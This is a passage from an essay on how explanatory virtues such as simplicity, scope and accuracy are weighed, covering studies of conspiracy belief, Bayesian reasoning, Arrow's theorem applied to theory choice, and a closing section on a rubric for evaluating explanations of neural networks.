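People rated the conspiracy theories as slightly more complex even when the number of elements was the same. Marsh and colleagues suggest that secrecy may imply further causes that the explanation leaves out. The negative correlations for factual explanations were not statistically significant.

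The positive correlations are harder to reconcile with the imbalance account than they look. Someone who gives simplicity no weight should be indifferent to complexity, unless they think the more complex theory also fits better or they value complexity for its own sake. The correlations also compare people with one another. Those who rated the conspiracy theories as more complex on average believed them more, but this does not show that complicating a theory makes it more believable. A believer may see an intricate plot in a theory that a sceptic considers a crude falsehood. Participants also disagreed about what complexity meant, with some mentioning the number of components and others how hard an explanation was to understand.

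The imbalance account also assumes that conspiracy theories have unusual explanatory reach, but most people don't see that reach in them. In *Go Big or Go Hoax*, Marsh and Kleinberg collected 40 little-known conspiracy theories about health, technology, celebrities, politics and the paranormal. They had 400 people each rate 20 explanations, either all conspiratorial or all factual. Factual explanations scored 45.3 out of 100 for how much they explained, against 32.3 for conspiracy theories, and scored higher in all five domains. They also scored higher, 55.5 against 35.1, for how well they would accommodate new discoveries, which was Marsh and Kleinberg's measure of latent scope.

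This counts against the idea that conspiracy theories look like broad explanations to everyone, but it is weaker evidence about believers. The higher people rated a conspiracy theory's explanatory scope, the more they tended to believe it, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.51 for factual explanations. Believers may see breadth that others miss, or they may rate the scope highly because they already believe the theory and so expect new discoveries to fit it. The short passages also presented each theory separately, so they could not show how one group of plotters is supposed to connect many events. Scope, as the participants rated it, also differs from co-explanation, because an explanation can cover many facts without making any of them more informative about the others.

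Some people see virtues in a conspiracy theory and still reject it. Mirabile and Horne (2019), in *Explanatory Virtues and Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, asked people about four well-known theories, including the claims that the American government organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals. They analysed answers from 301 people in one experiment and 335 in another. Participants judged whether each theory was simple, coherent and broad, described a mechanism, sounded expert and gave a feeling of understanding. Believers saw more of these virtues, but nearly a third of non-believers also credited a theory with a virtue.

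Mirabile and Horne expected theories to seem better when the passage attacked the official account than when it argued for the conspiracy directly. The reverse generally happened, although the attacks sounded more expert. Pointing out errant data may therefore do little for a theory's other virtues, at least in a short passage. Mirabile and Horne did not ask participants about the official explanations, so the experiments can't show whether anyone thought the conspiracy theory was better. Non-believers did recognise virtues in the theories. They may give those virtues less weight, which would fit the imbalance account, or they may simply have found the plot less plausible to begin with.

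### Unusual weights or unusual background beliefs

A rival account from philosophy is that the difference lies in people's background beliefs. On this account, believers may update as Bayes' rule requires and still protect a central belief by giving up doubtful auxiliary hypotheses, as astronomers did when they kept Newton's theory. Believers in a conspiracy theory usually give up the hypothesis that some official source is honest.

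Suppose two people each think there is a 60% chance that an agency plotted something. An inquiry then clears the agency. An honest inquiry would never clear it if there was a plot, but in every other case the agency was certain to be cleared. One person had given the inquiry a 95% chance of being honest, and their belief in the plot falls to 7%. The other had given it a 20% chance, and their belief falls only to 55%. Both have followed Bayes' rule. If the second person thinks that a single cover-up controls every inquiry, further reports clearing the agency will hardly change their mind.

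This also explains why people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, because a general belief that the authorities lie makes many separate plots more plausible. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's first reason for suspecting that the weights are responsible therefore supports the rival account just as well.

Defenders of the rival account allow that some such beliefs may be irrational, and they judge this over the long run. A reasonable set of beliefs should settle down and pass new tests, while a bad one needs a new excuse each time. Keeley's argument adds a constraint on the background beliefs. The early reports of a warning in Oklahoma City came from the press, so someone who trusts them but dismisses the rest of the coverage needs a reason for the difference. Distrusting the press completely would remove much of the errant data along with the evidence against the theory.

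The two accounts make different predictions when the strength of the evidence varies. Suppose an ordinary reasoner starts a conspiracy theory ten bits behind the official explanation. A second person starts it only four bits behind, and a third starts it ten bits behind but doubles the weight on co-explanation. The table shows the theory's overall lead for each person.

| Theory's lead in co-explanation, in bits | Ordinary reasoner | Unusual prior | Double weight on co-explanation |
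|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| 2 | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| 6 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 10 | 0 | +6 | +10 |

When the lead is six bits, the second and third people both think the theory is four times as probable as the official account, so we couldn't distinguish them from a single rating. We could distinguish them from ratings at several levels of evidence, because a person with an unusual prior stays the same distance from the ordinary reasoner, while a person with an unusual weight moves further away as the evidence increases.

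Even this test fails for simplicity, because the weight someone gives to simplicity can't be separated from the size of the penalty they apply to complexity. "Undervalues simplicity" and "thinks the world is complicated" therefore describe the same judgements. Contextual priors are easier to test, because a researcher can tell people how common each cause is and measure how strongly they respond.

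In the diagnosis experiment by Hattersley and colleagues, conspiracy mentality (a general tendency to suspect secret plots) was unrelated to a preference for either likelihood term. This counts against the version of the imbalance account in which believers overvalue co-explanation in particular. The result cannot rule out that they overvalue both terms equally, because the experiment only compared the two terms with each other.

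Better evidence for a general difference in judgement comes from a task unrelated to governments. *People who endorse implausible conspiracy theories prefer complexity to simplicity* reports two studies, in which 246 and 794 people chose the curve that best represented a scatterplot. Those who endorsed implausible conspiracy theories preferred more complex curves, even when simpler ones fitted equally well. Distrust of officials could hardly explain this preference. When the fit was equal, giving extra weight to fit could not explain it either, unless people thought the complex curve fitted better, as participants did in the earlier curve-fitting experiments. The result suggests either a preference for complexity itself or a mistake about fit.

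Other experiments suggest that trust in authorities matters. In three studies with 1,765 participants in total, researchers invented controversial events and varied which explanation the authorities endorsed. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality generally favoured the conspiratorial explanation. In some of the studies, this link disappeared when the authorities endorsed the conspiracy and rejected the alternative. Distrust of authority would explain that result, whereas the link should have remained if it came from a fixed taste for hidden connections.

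Tracking people's judgements as evidence arrives could also help distinguish the two accounts. PsyPost's *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories* describes a study in which people rated explanations of fictitious events, then received information that discredited some of them. Conspiracy mentality predicted how plausible people found conspiracy theories at every stage. Both accounts predict that people with different levels of conspiracy mentality will continue to differ in their judgements, so researchers would need to know whether this difference grew or shrank by more than the evidence justified.

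The choice of theories matters as well, because some conspiracies are real. In Watergate, President Nixon's administration covered up its part in a burglary at its opponents' headquarters. The case has every feature that Keeley lists for unwarranted conspiracy theories, including a false official story and errant data. Investigators who suspected a cover-up had to reject the administration's denials, and tapes from Nixon's office later proved the investigators right. Someone with little trust in officials would have reached the truth early. Keeley concludes that no definition can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance.

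According to *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition*, most research treats conspiracy theories as irrational beliefs that contradict everyday knowledge. If a study includes only absurd theories, whatever leads people to believe them will look like a flaw in reasoning. In related work, thinking skills and styles predicted belief in extremely implausible theories but not in plausible ones. The imbalance account may therefore explain the belief that the earth is flat better than the suspicion that an agency hid a mistake, which differences in trust may be enough to explain.

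### Contact with people who judge explanations differently

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think that people keep the virtues in balance partly by paying attention to one another. DeDeo told the Santa Fe Institute that conspiracy theorists often have a "lopsided aesthetic", and that dealing with people who have other ideas of what makes an explanation satisfying keeps us honest. There is no experiment on this in the institute's article, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

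In the example of diseases X and Y, doubling the weight on descriptiveness favoured X by exactly as much as doubling the weight on co-explanation favoured Y. If two doctors with these opposite imbalances average their scores, the errors cancel and they reach the right answer. Two doctors with the same imbalance would only confirm each other's mistake. Wojtowicz and DeDeo therefore ask whether joining an extremist movement strengthens its members' existing imbalances.

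If believers differ from other people mainly in whom they trust, someone trying to change their minds needs to be trusted but need not judge explanations differently. Someone who thinks that officials lie might listen to a friend who shares their love of hidden connections but has worked for the agency involved and can describe how it handles secrets. A stranger with perfectly balanced judgement might have no effect if they relied on official reports. Researchers could test this by independently varying how a conversation partner judges explanations and how much the believer trusts that partner.

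## Whether the virtues can be combined into one ranking

Two people may agree about which theory is the most accurate, which is the simplest and which has the widest scope, and still disagree about which is best. A rule that combined the separate rankings into one would settle the disagreement. Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable rules, while Okasha uses a theorem about voting to raise the possibility that there are none.

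### Treating virtues as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1951. It concerns rules that turn the preferences of individual voters into a single ranking for society. Okasha treats each virtue as a voter, so that simplicity "votes" by ranking theories from the simplest to the most complicated. Arrow's four conditions then become:

- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
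- A theory that beats another on every virtue ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each virtue ranks those two, and not on where a third theory stands.
- No virtue is a dictator, which would mean that its preference between two theories always prevailed.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four when there are three or more theories to rank.

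Majority voting shows how things go wrong. Suppose three virtues rank theories A, B and C as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose scientists compare three theories, A, B and C, on accuracy, simplicity and scope, and prefer whichever of two theories does better on most of these virtues. A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Whichever theory they choose, another does better on two of the three virtues. If they compare two theories first and then compare the winner with the third, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

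Awarding points avoids cycles but breaks the third condition. Suppose only accuracy and simplicity count, and a theory gets two points for each first place and one for each second. If accuracy ranks the theories A, B, C and simplicity ranks them B, C, A, then B beats A by three points to two. Now suppose C turns out to be more accurate and less simple than anyone thought, so that accuracy ranks the theories A, C, B and simplicity ranks them B, A, C. A now beats B by three points to two, although nothing has changed in how A compares with B on either virtue.

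The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, and most of Kuhn's own examples, such as oxygen against phlogiston, were choices of that kind. Okasha doubts that this exception helps much. Climate scientists compare many models, and anyone who finds a correlation between two quantities has at least three explanations to consider, since either quantity might cause the other or something else might cause both.

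A strict empiricist could instead accept a dictator, ranking theories by accuracy and using simplicity only to break ties. This rule satisfies the other three conditions. But two theories hardly ever fit noisy data equally well, so simplicity would almost never matter, and the gardener with the seedling would have to choose the degree-4 curve over the straight line.

### Ways round the theorem

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated* (2015), the philosopher Michael Morreau defends Kuhn against Okasha by objecting to the first condition. Okasha (2015) sets out the objection in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. A voter could have preferred a different party, and different data could have reversed the order of two theories on accuracy, but no discovery could have made the simpler of two theories the less simple one. A rule for choosing theories therefore need not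 handle every combination of rankings, and Arrow's proof fails without that requirement.

This removes the proof of impossibility but does not supply a good rule. Suppose that A is always the simplest of three theories and C always the least simple, while accuracy may rank them in any order. If the rule uses only these two rankings, must rank one theory above the other whenever they conflict, and may not let either virtue settle every comparison by itself, only two rules meet the remaining conditions. One always puts A first, however badly it fits the data, and ranks B and C by accuracy. The other always puts C last, however well it fits, and ranks A and B by accuracy.

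Okasha prefers a reply that the economist Amartya Sen first gave for voting. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they ignore whether A is slightly or vastly more accurate than B. Sen showed that a rule that also uses the sizes of the differences still needs some way to compare one voter's gains with another's.

Percentage differences are sometimes enough to rank two theories. Suppose accuracy and scope each have a true zero, and a new theory has 10% less scope than an old one but is 15% more accurate. Multiplying the two scores ranks the new theory higher, because 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035, and this result doesn't depend on the units. However, a scientist who cares more about scope could square the scope score before multiplying, which gives about 0.93 and ranks the new theory lower. Both rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, so this way of avoiding his impossibility result brings back Kuhn's problem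 of having too many rules, as Okasha acknowledges.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, doubts that scientists often have such measurements. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Fruitfulness seems to allow only a ranking. Even accuracy depends on the measure chosen. One hypothesis might miss each of four readings by 2, while another misses one reading by 3 and gets the rest right. The first is less accurate by the sum of squared misses (16 against 9) but more accurate by the sum of fourth powers (64 against 81).

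Okasha says it is an exaggeration to call the use of squares purely conventional. He sees little real disagreement about the rest, because he claimed only that Sen's escape works in some cases. Bayes' rule can also sometimes settle the choice of measure, since squares suit normally distributed measurement errors and fourth powers suit errors of a different kind.

Scientists could also grade theories, as teachers grade essays. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* defends turning verdicts into scores that a rule can add up. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, considers grades that have an order but no numerical values. A rule could, for example, give each theory the middle of its three grades for accuracy, simplicity and scope. A third theory's grades would not affect how two others compare, so Arrow's third condition would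 hold. But scientists would still have to agree that "good" for simplicity is worth as much as "good" for accuracy.

### What happens on a single scale

The Bayesian score already puts prior and likelihood on a common scale. Okasha points out that it uses actual probabilities, so it can give different verdicts in two cases where the rankings are the same. If the missing colleague's dismissal had a prior of 1 in 128 instead of 1 in 1,024, flu would still have the higher prior and the lower likelihood, but dismissal would win by one bit. Probabilities also have to lie between 0 and 1, which limits the combinations that can arise. Okasha proves that this limit alone would not avoid Arrow's result, so the score must avoid it by using information that the rankings leave out.

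The theories in the voting cycle show what the common scale achieves. Suppose that A, B and C have log-likelihoods of −2, −4 and −8 bits for the facts they were meant to explain, and −4, −8 and −1 bits for facts from other fields, which represent scope here. They need 10, 3 and 5 separate assumptions. The theories therefore rank on each virtue as they did before. The table gives their total scores for three different penalties per assumption.

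| Penalty per assumption | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a bit | −11 | −13.5 | −11.5 | A |
| One bit | −16 | −15 | −14 | C |
| Two bits | −26 | −18 | −19 | B |

Each row gives a definite ranking, so there is no longer a cycle. But each theory ranks first in one of the rows, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which row is right, so people who disagreed about how to weigh simplicity against accuracy now disagree about the prior.

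Stegenga objects that turning the virtues into probabilities requires a rule, which would itself be subject to Arrow's theorem. That is true of a rule that starts only from rankings, but descriptiveness and co-explanation are already log-probabilities. Simplicity does have to be converted into bits, and the difficulty there is that many conversion rates are possible, as Kuhn would have expected.

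One benefit of moving the dispute into the priors is that evidence can shrink it. If scientists collected four times as much evidence of the same kind, all the log-likelihoods would be four times as large, and A would rank first under any of the three weightings.

### Whether explanation adds anything to probability

If the Bayesian score ranks hypotheses by itself, explanatory quality may have nothing left to contribute. Bas van Fraassen argued for something close to this, and McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, set out the argument in these steps. A theory that says everything another theory says, and more, cannot be the more probable of the two. A feature gives people a reason to believe a theory only if it makes the theory more probable. Good explanations tend to be good because they say more, so their explanatory quality gives no reason to believe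 them.

McCain and Poston grant the first step but point out that it applies only when one theory contains the other, as in Popper's objection to the simplicity postulate. Newton replaced Kepler's laws with a more general theory rather than adding information to them, so we cannot use the first step to determine which was more probable.

They also think the argument proves too much. Someone who finds last night's pizza gone from the fridge may conclude that a roommate ate it. Adding that belief makes the person's whole set of beliefs less likely to be entirely true, but so does adding any belief that is less than certain. By the same reasoning, nobody should believe that a card drawn at random won't be the king of hearts, even though that belief has a 98% chance of being true.

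Their positive case uses two rival explanations of two facts. The first starts with a probability of 0.3 and gives each fact a probability of 0.9. The second starts at 0.7 and gives each fact 0.3. If the facts are independent under each explanation, observing both raises the probability of the first to 0.79. The better explanation is now the more probable one, which shows that explanatory success and probability can coincide. But the gain comes entirely from the first explanation's likelihood, which is nine times that of the second, so van Fraassen could accept the calculation and still deny that explanation adds anything of its own.

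McCain and Poston also answer that support can grow without any change in probability. A die that looks fair has a 5/6 chance of not landing on 1. After a million rolls, about a sixth of them 1s, the chance is the same but there is far more evidence for it. Similarly, learning how smoking causes cancer adds support to the claim that it does, which statistics had already made nearly certain. If the statistics turned out to be fraudulent, the mechanism would still support the claim. A Bayesian can describe both cases using other probabilities. The rolls raise the probability that the die is fair, and learning the mechanism raises the conditional probability that smoking causes cancer given that the statistics are worthless.

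Douven goes further than McCain and Poston by giving the best explanation a bonus. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga holds instead that explanation has to work through Bayes' rule. He argues that rules such as Douven's make people contradict themselves when a fact has explanations at more than one level.

In the urn example, Douven's rule can give two different probabilities for the same hypothesis, depending on where it is applied. After someone drew a violet ball, the rule gave a probability of 75% that the urn was mostly violet. Suppose that either Ann or Bob filled the urn, with equal probability, and that 90% of Ann's urns are mostly violet but only 10% of Bob's are. The probability that Ann filled this one should then be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 70%. But "Ann filled it" also explains the violet ball better than "Bob filled it", and applying Douven's rule directly to these two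 hypotheses, with the same bonus, gives Ann 72.5%. Bayes' rule gives 63% either way.

Douven could reply that the bonus belongs at only one level, but then the answer depends on which level someone picks. This seems a more serious problem than the slow losses Pettigrew described, because it arises even without bets or a long run. Elliott notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism* that some philosophers give explanation the more modest role of helping to set priors, while others, like Dellsén, treat it as a shortcut to Bayes' rule.

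### Whether the virtues measure explanatory quality

Elliott asks whether the virtues have much to do with explanation. Harman and Lipton took them as signs of how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true. Elliott offers four cases in which one hypothesis is clearly more virtuous than another but would explain the evidence no better.

In one example, a friend arrives without the drink she was asked to buy. Perhaps the shop had run out, or perhaps it had run out and she had also forgotten her wallet. The first hypothesis is simpler and deserves more confidence, but if the second were true, we would understand the missing drink at least as well. In another example, the illusionist Uri Geller failed to show any paranormal powers on the *Tonight Show* in 1973, after a professional magician had advised the programme on how to prevent cheating. Geller blamed an off night. That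 excuse is plainly ad hoc, but if Geller really had such powers and was having an off night, the failure would make perfect sense.

A third case is a creationist's proposal that the universe is under 10,000 years old and that light used to travel much faster. This would explain the visibility of distant stars as well as the standard account does, but it is far less plausible. Elliott concludes that people should keep using the virtues but stop describing them as measures of explanatory quality, and suggests the name "inference to the best theory".

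These three cases are convincing, and they fit the Bayesian score well. In each, the weaker hypothesis makes the evidence about as likely as its rival does, but loses because its prior is lower. The fourth case, about unification, is less persuasive. In it, all the boxer dogs in a park have short tails, and either owners had every tail cropped or some of the dogs were born that way. Elliott counts the first hypothesis as more unified, but both make every short tail certain, so neither has any co-explanation. The case doesn't test the kind of unification that Copernicus's system had, where one number in a planet's motion fixes another. Someone who thinks this kind of connection deepens understanding can accept all four of Elliott's verdicts.

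### Believing a theory and working on it

Van Fraassen distinguishes believing a theory from accepting it. Acceptance involves believing only that the theory agrees with everything observable, and using it as a basis for research. On this view, a theory's informativeness can be a reason to accept it but not to believe it.

The difference between believing a hypothesis and using it is even sharper when a scientist chooses what to test next. Suppose one hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true and takes 52 weeks to test, while a rival has a 10% chance and takes one week. A scientist who tests them one at a time, and stops on finding the true one, will spend 52.4 weeks on average by starting with the more probable hypothesis and 47.8 weeks by starting with the other. The scientist should therefore test the less probable hypothesis first, while still believing that the other is more likely to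 be true.

Anyone who ranks theories on a single scale has to say what the ranking is for. Ease of testing and fruitfulness matter a great deal when deciding which theories to work on, but a rule that counted them as evidence would make convenient theories look more probable than they are.

### Which virtues scientists mention

In *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched scientists' publications in the JSTOR archive in December 2019 for words such as "simple", "consistent" and "accurate" within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". The table shows the virtue that came up most often in each of five fields, with its share of the publications that used the word at the top of the column.

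| | Theory | Hypothesis | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Simplicity, 19% | Simplicity, 7% | Simplicity, 26% |
| Chemistry | Simplicity, 10% | Consistency, 3% | Simplicity, 21% |
| Astronomy | Simplicity, 6% | Consistency, 6% | Accuracy, 23% |
| Biological sciences | Simplicity, 3% | Consistency, 9% | Simplicity and accuracy, 12% each |
| Ecology and evolutionary biology | Simplicity and consistency, 3% each | Consistency, 9% | Accuracy, 17% |

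In psychology, consistency ranked first for both theories (6%) and hypotheses (11%). Mizrahi concludes that scientists appeal to the virtues openly but not often, and that they appeal to accuracy, consistency and simplicity more often than to scope, fruitfulness or testability.

Some of these figures probably measure something else. The sentence "our results are consistent with this hypothesis" would count as praising the hypothesis for consistency, although it only reports that the data agree with the hypothesis. "We fit the model to the data" would count towards accuracy. Such phrases are common and may be why consistency scores so high for hypotheses and accuracy for models. The chemistry sample also has only 101 publications that mention a hypothesis, so 3% is about three papers.

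The low word counts are weak evidence that the virtues matter little, because scientists can prefer the simpler of two models without saying so in print. Word counts also cannot show how scientists weigh one virtue against another. Cases in which accuracy and simplicity conflict are more useful for that, provided someone has recorded how much of each is lost by favoring the other.

### Thresholds instead of exchange rates

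The philosophers John Roberts and James Woodward doubt that scientists ever trade accuracy for simplicity. On their account, simplicity counts only once a theory describes the facts well enough. Woodward cites Einstein, who wanted the basic elements of a theory to be as simple and as few as possible, as long as the theory still adequately represented every piece of experience.

In *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off*, Linnemann and Michels (2025) examine this claim using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for formulas that fit a set of data. The program can report the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. Removing every formula that another one beats on both accuracy and simplicity leaves a Pareto front, a set in which any formula that is more accurate than another is also less simple.

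In one search, a program by Udrescu and colleagues looked for the kinetic energy of a moving body. Along most of the front, longer formulas were only slightly more accurate, or no more accurate at all. At two points, a small increase in length brought a sudden jump in accuracy, and these were the points where the program had found the two formulas that physicists use:

mv²/2 and mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

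Here m is the body's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. The first is Newton's formula and the second is Einstein's.

Every formula on the front is best under some weighting of the virtues. To choose among them, Linnemann and Michels suggest setting a threshold for loss of accuracy and taking the simplest formula that can't be simplified further without exceeding it. They add that the threshold depends on the context. Newton's formula gives a value 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 19% too low at half the speed of light. An engineer who can tolerate a 1% error can therefore use it for any spacecraft yet built, but not for the particles in an accelerator. Linnemann and Michels treat their conclusions as tentative, and the programs they discuss rely on physical assumptions that people build in.

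A threshold offers another way around Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule ranks every theory that meets a fixed standard of accuracy above every theory that fails it, then ranks those that pass by simplicity and those that fail by accuracy. This rule satisfies all four conditions if it may use measured accuracy as well as rankings. It needs only a ranking of theories by simplicity, which partly answers Stegenga's worry about virtues that nobody can quantify. Its weakness is that a tiny difference in accuracy near the threshold can outweigh any difference in simplicity. With an error limit of 1%, a formula with twenty terms and 0.99% error would beat a formula with two terms and 1.01% error.

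Linnemann and Michels argue that a threshold and a trade-off are compatible, since what looks like a threshold may be a very strong preference for accuracy. The Bayesian score behaves this way when data are plentiful. Suppose a longer formula is exactly right, while a simple one is always off by a fixed fraction of the typical measurement error but has a 20-bit advantage in its prior. With 1,000 readings, the two score equally, on average, when that fraction is about one sixth, and with 100,000 readings, when it is about one sixtieth. A scientist with that much data will reject almost any simple formula with a detectable error, and may feel that simplicity never had a chance to compete, although the simple formula's prior advantage is still 20 bits.

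### A rubric for explanations of neural networks

Researchers have many methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network but no agreed way to judge the explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the definitions of Wojtowicz and DeDeo with criteria from Kuhn, Deutsch and philosophers who stress general laws to make a rubric of which virtues each method takes into account. Compact proofs, which are short formal proofs that a network will reach a certain level of accuracy, do well, and a researcher who understands how the network works can usually write a shorter one. The rubric can show that a method leaves out simplicity or doesn't test whether an explanation is easy to vary. It does not add the virtues up, so when one explanation of a network is simpler and another fits its behaviour better, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each virtue. They also have to choose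 a measure of simplicity and decide which parts of the network's behaviour count as separate facts.
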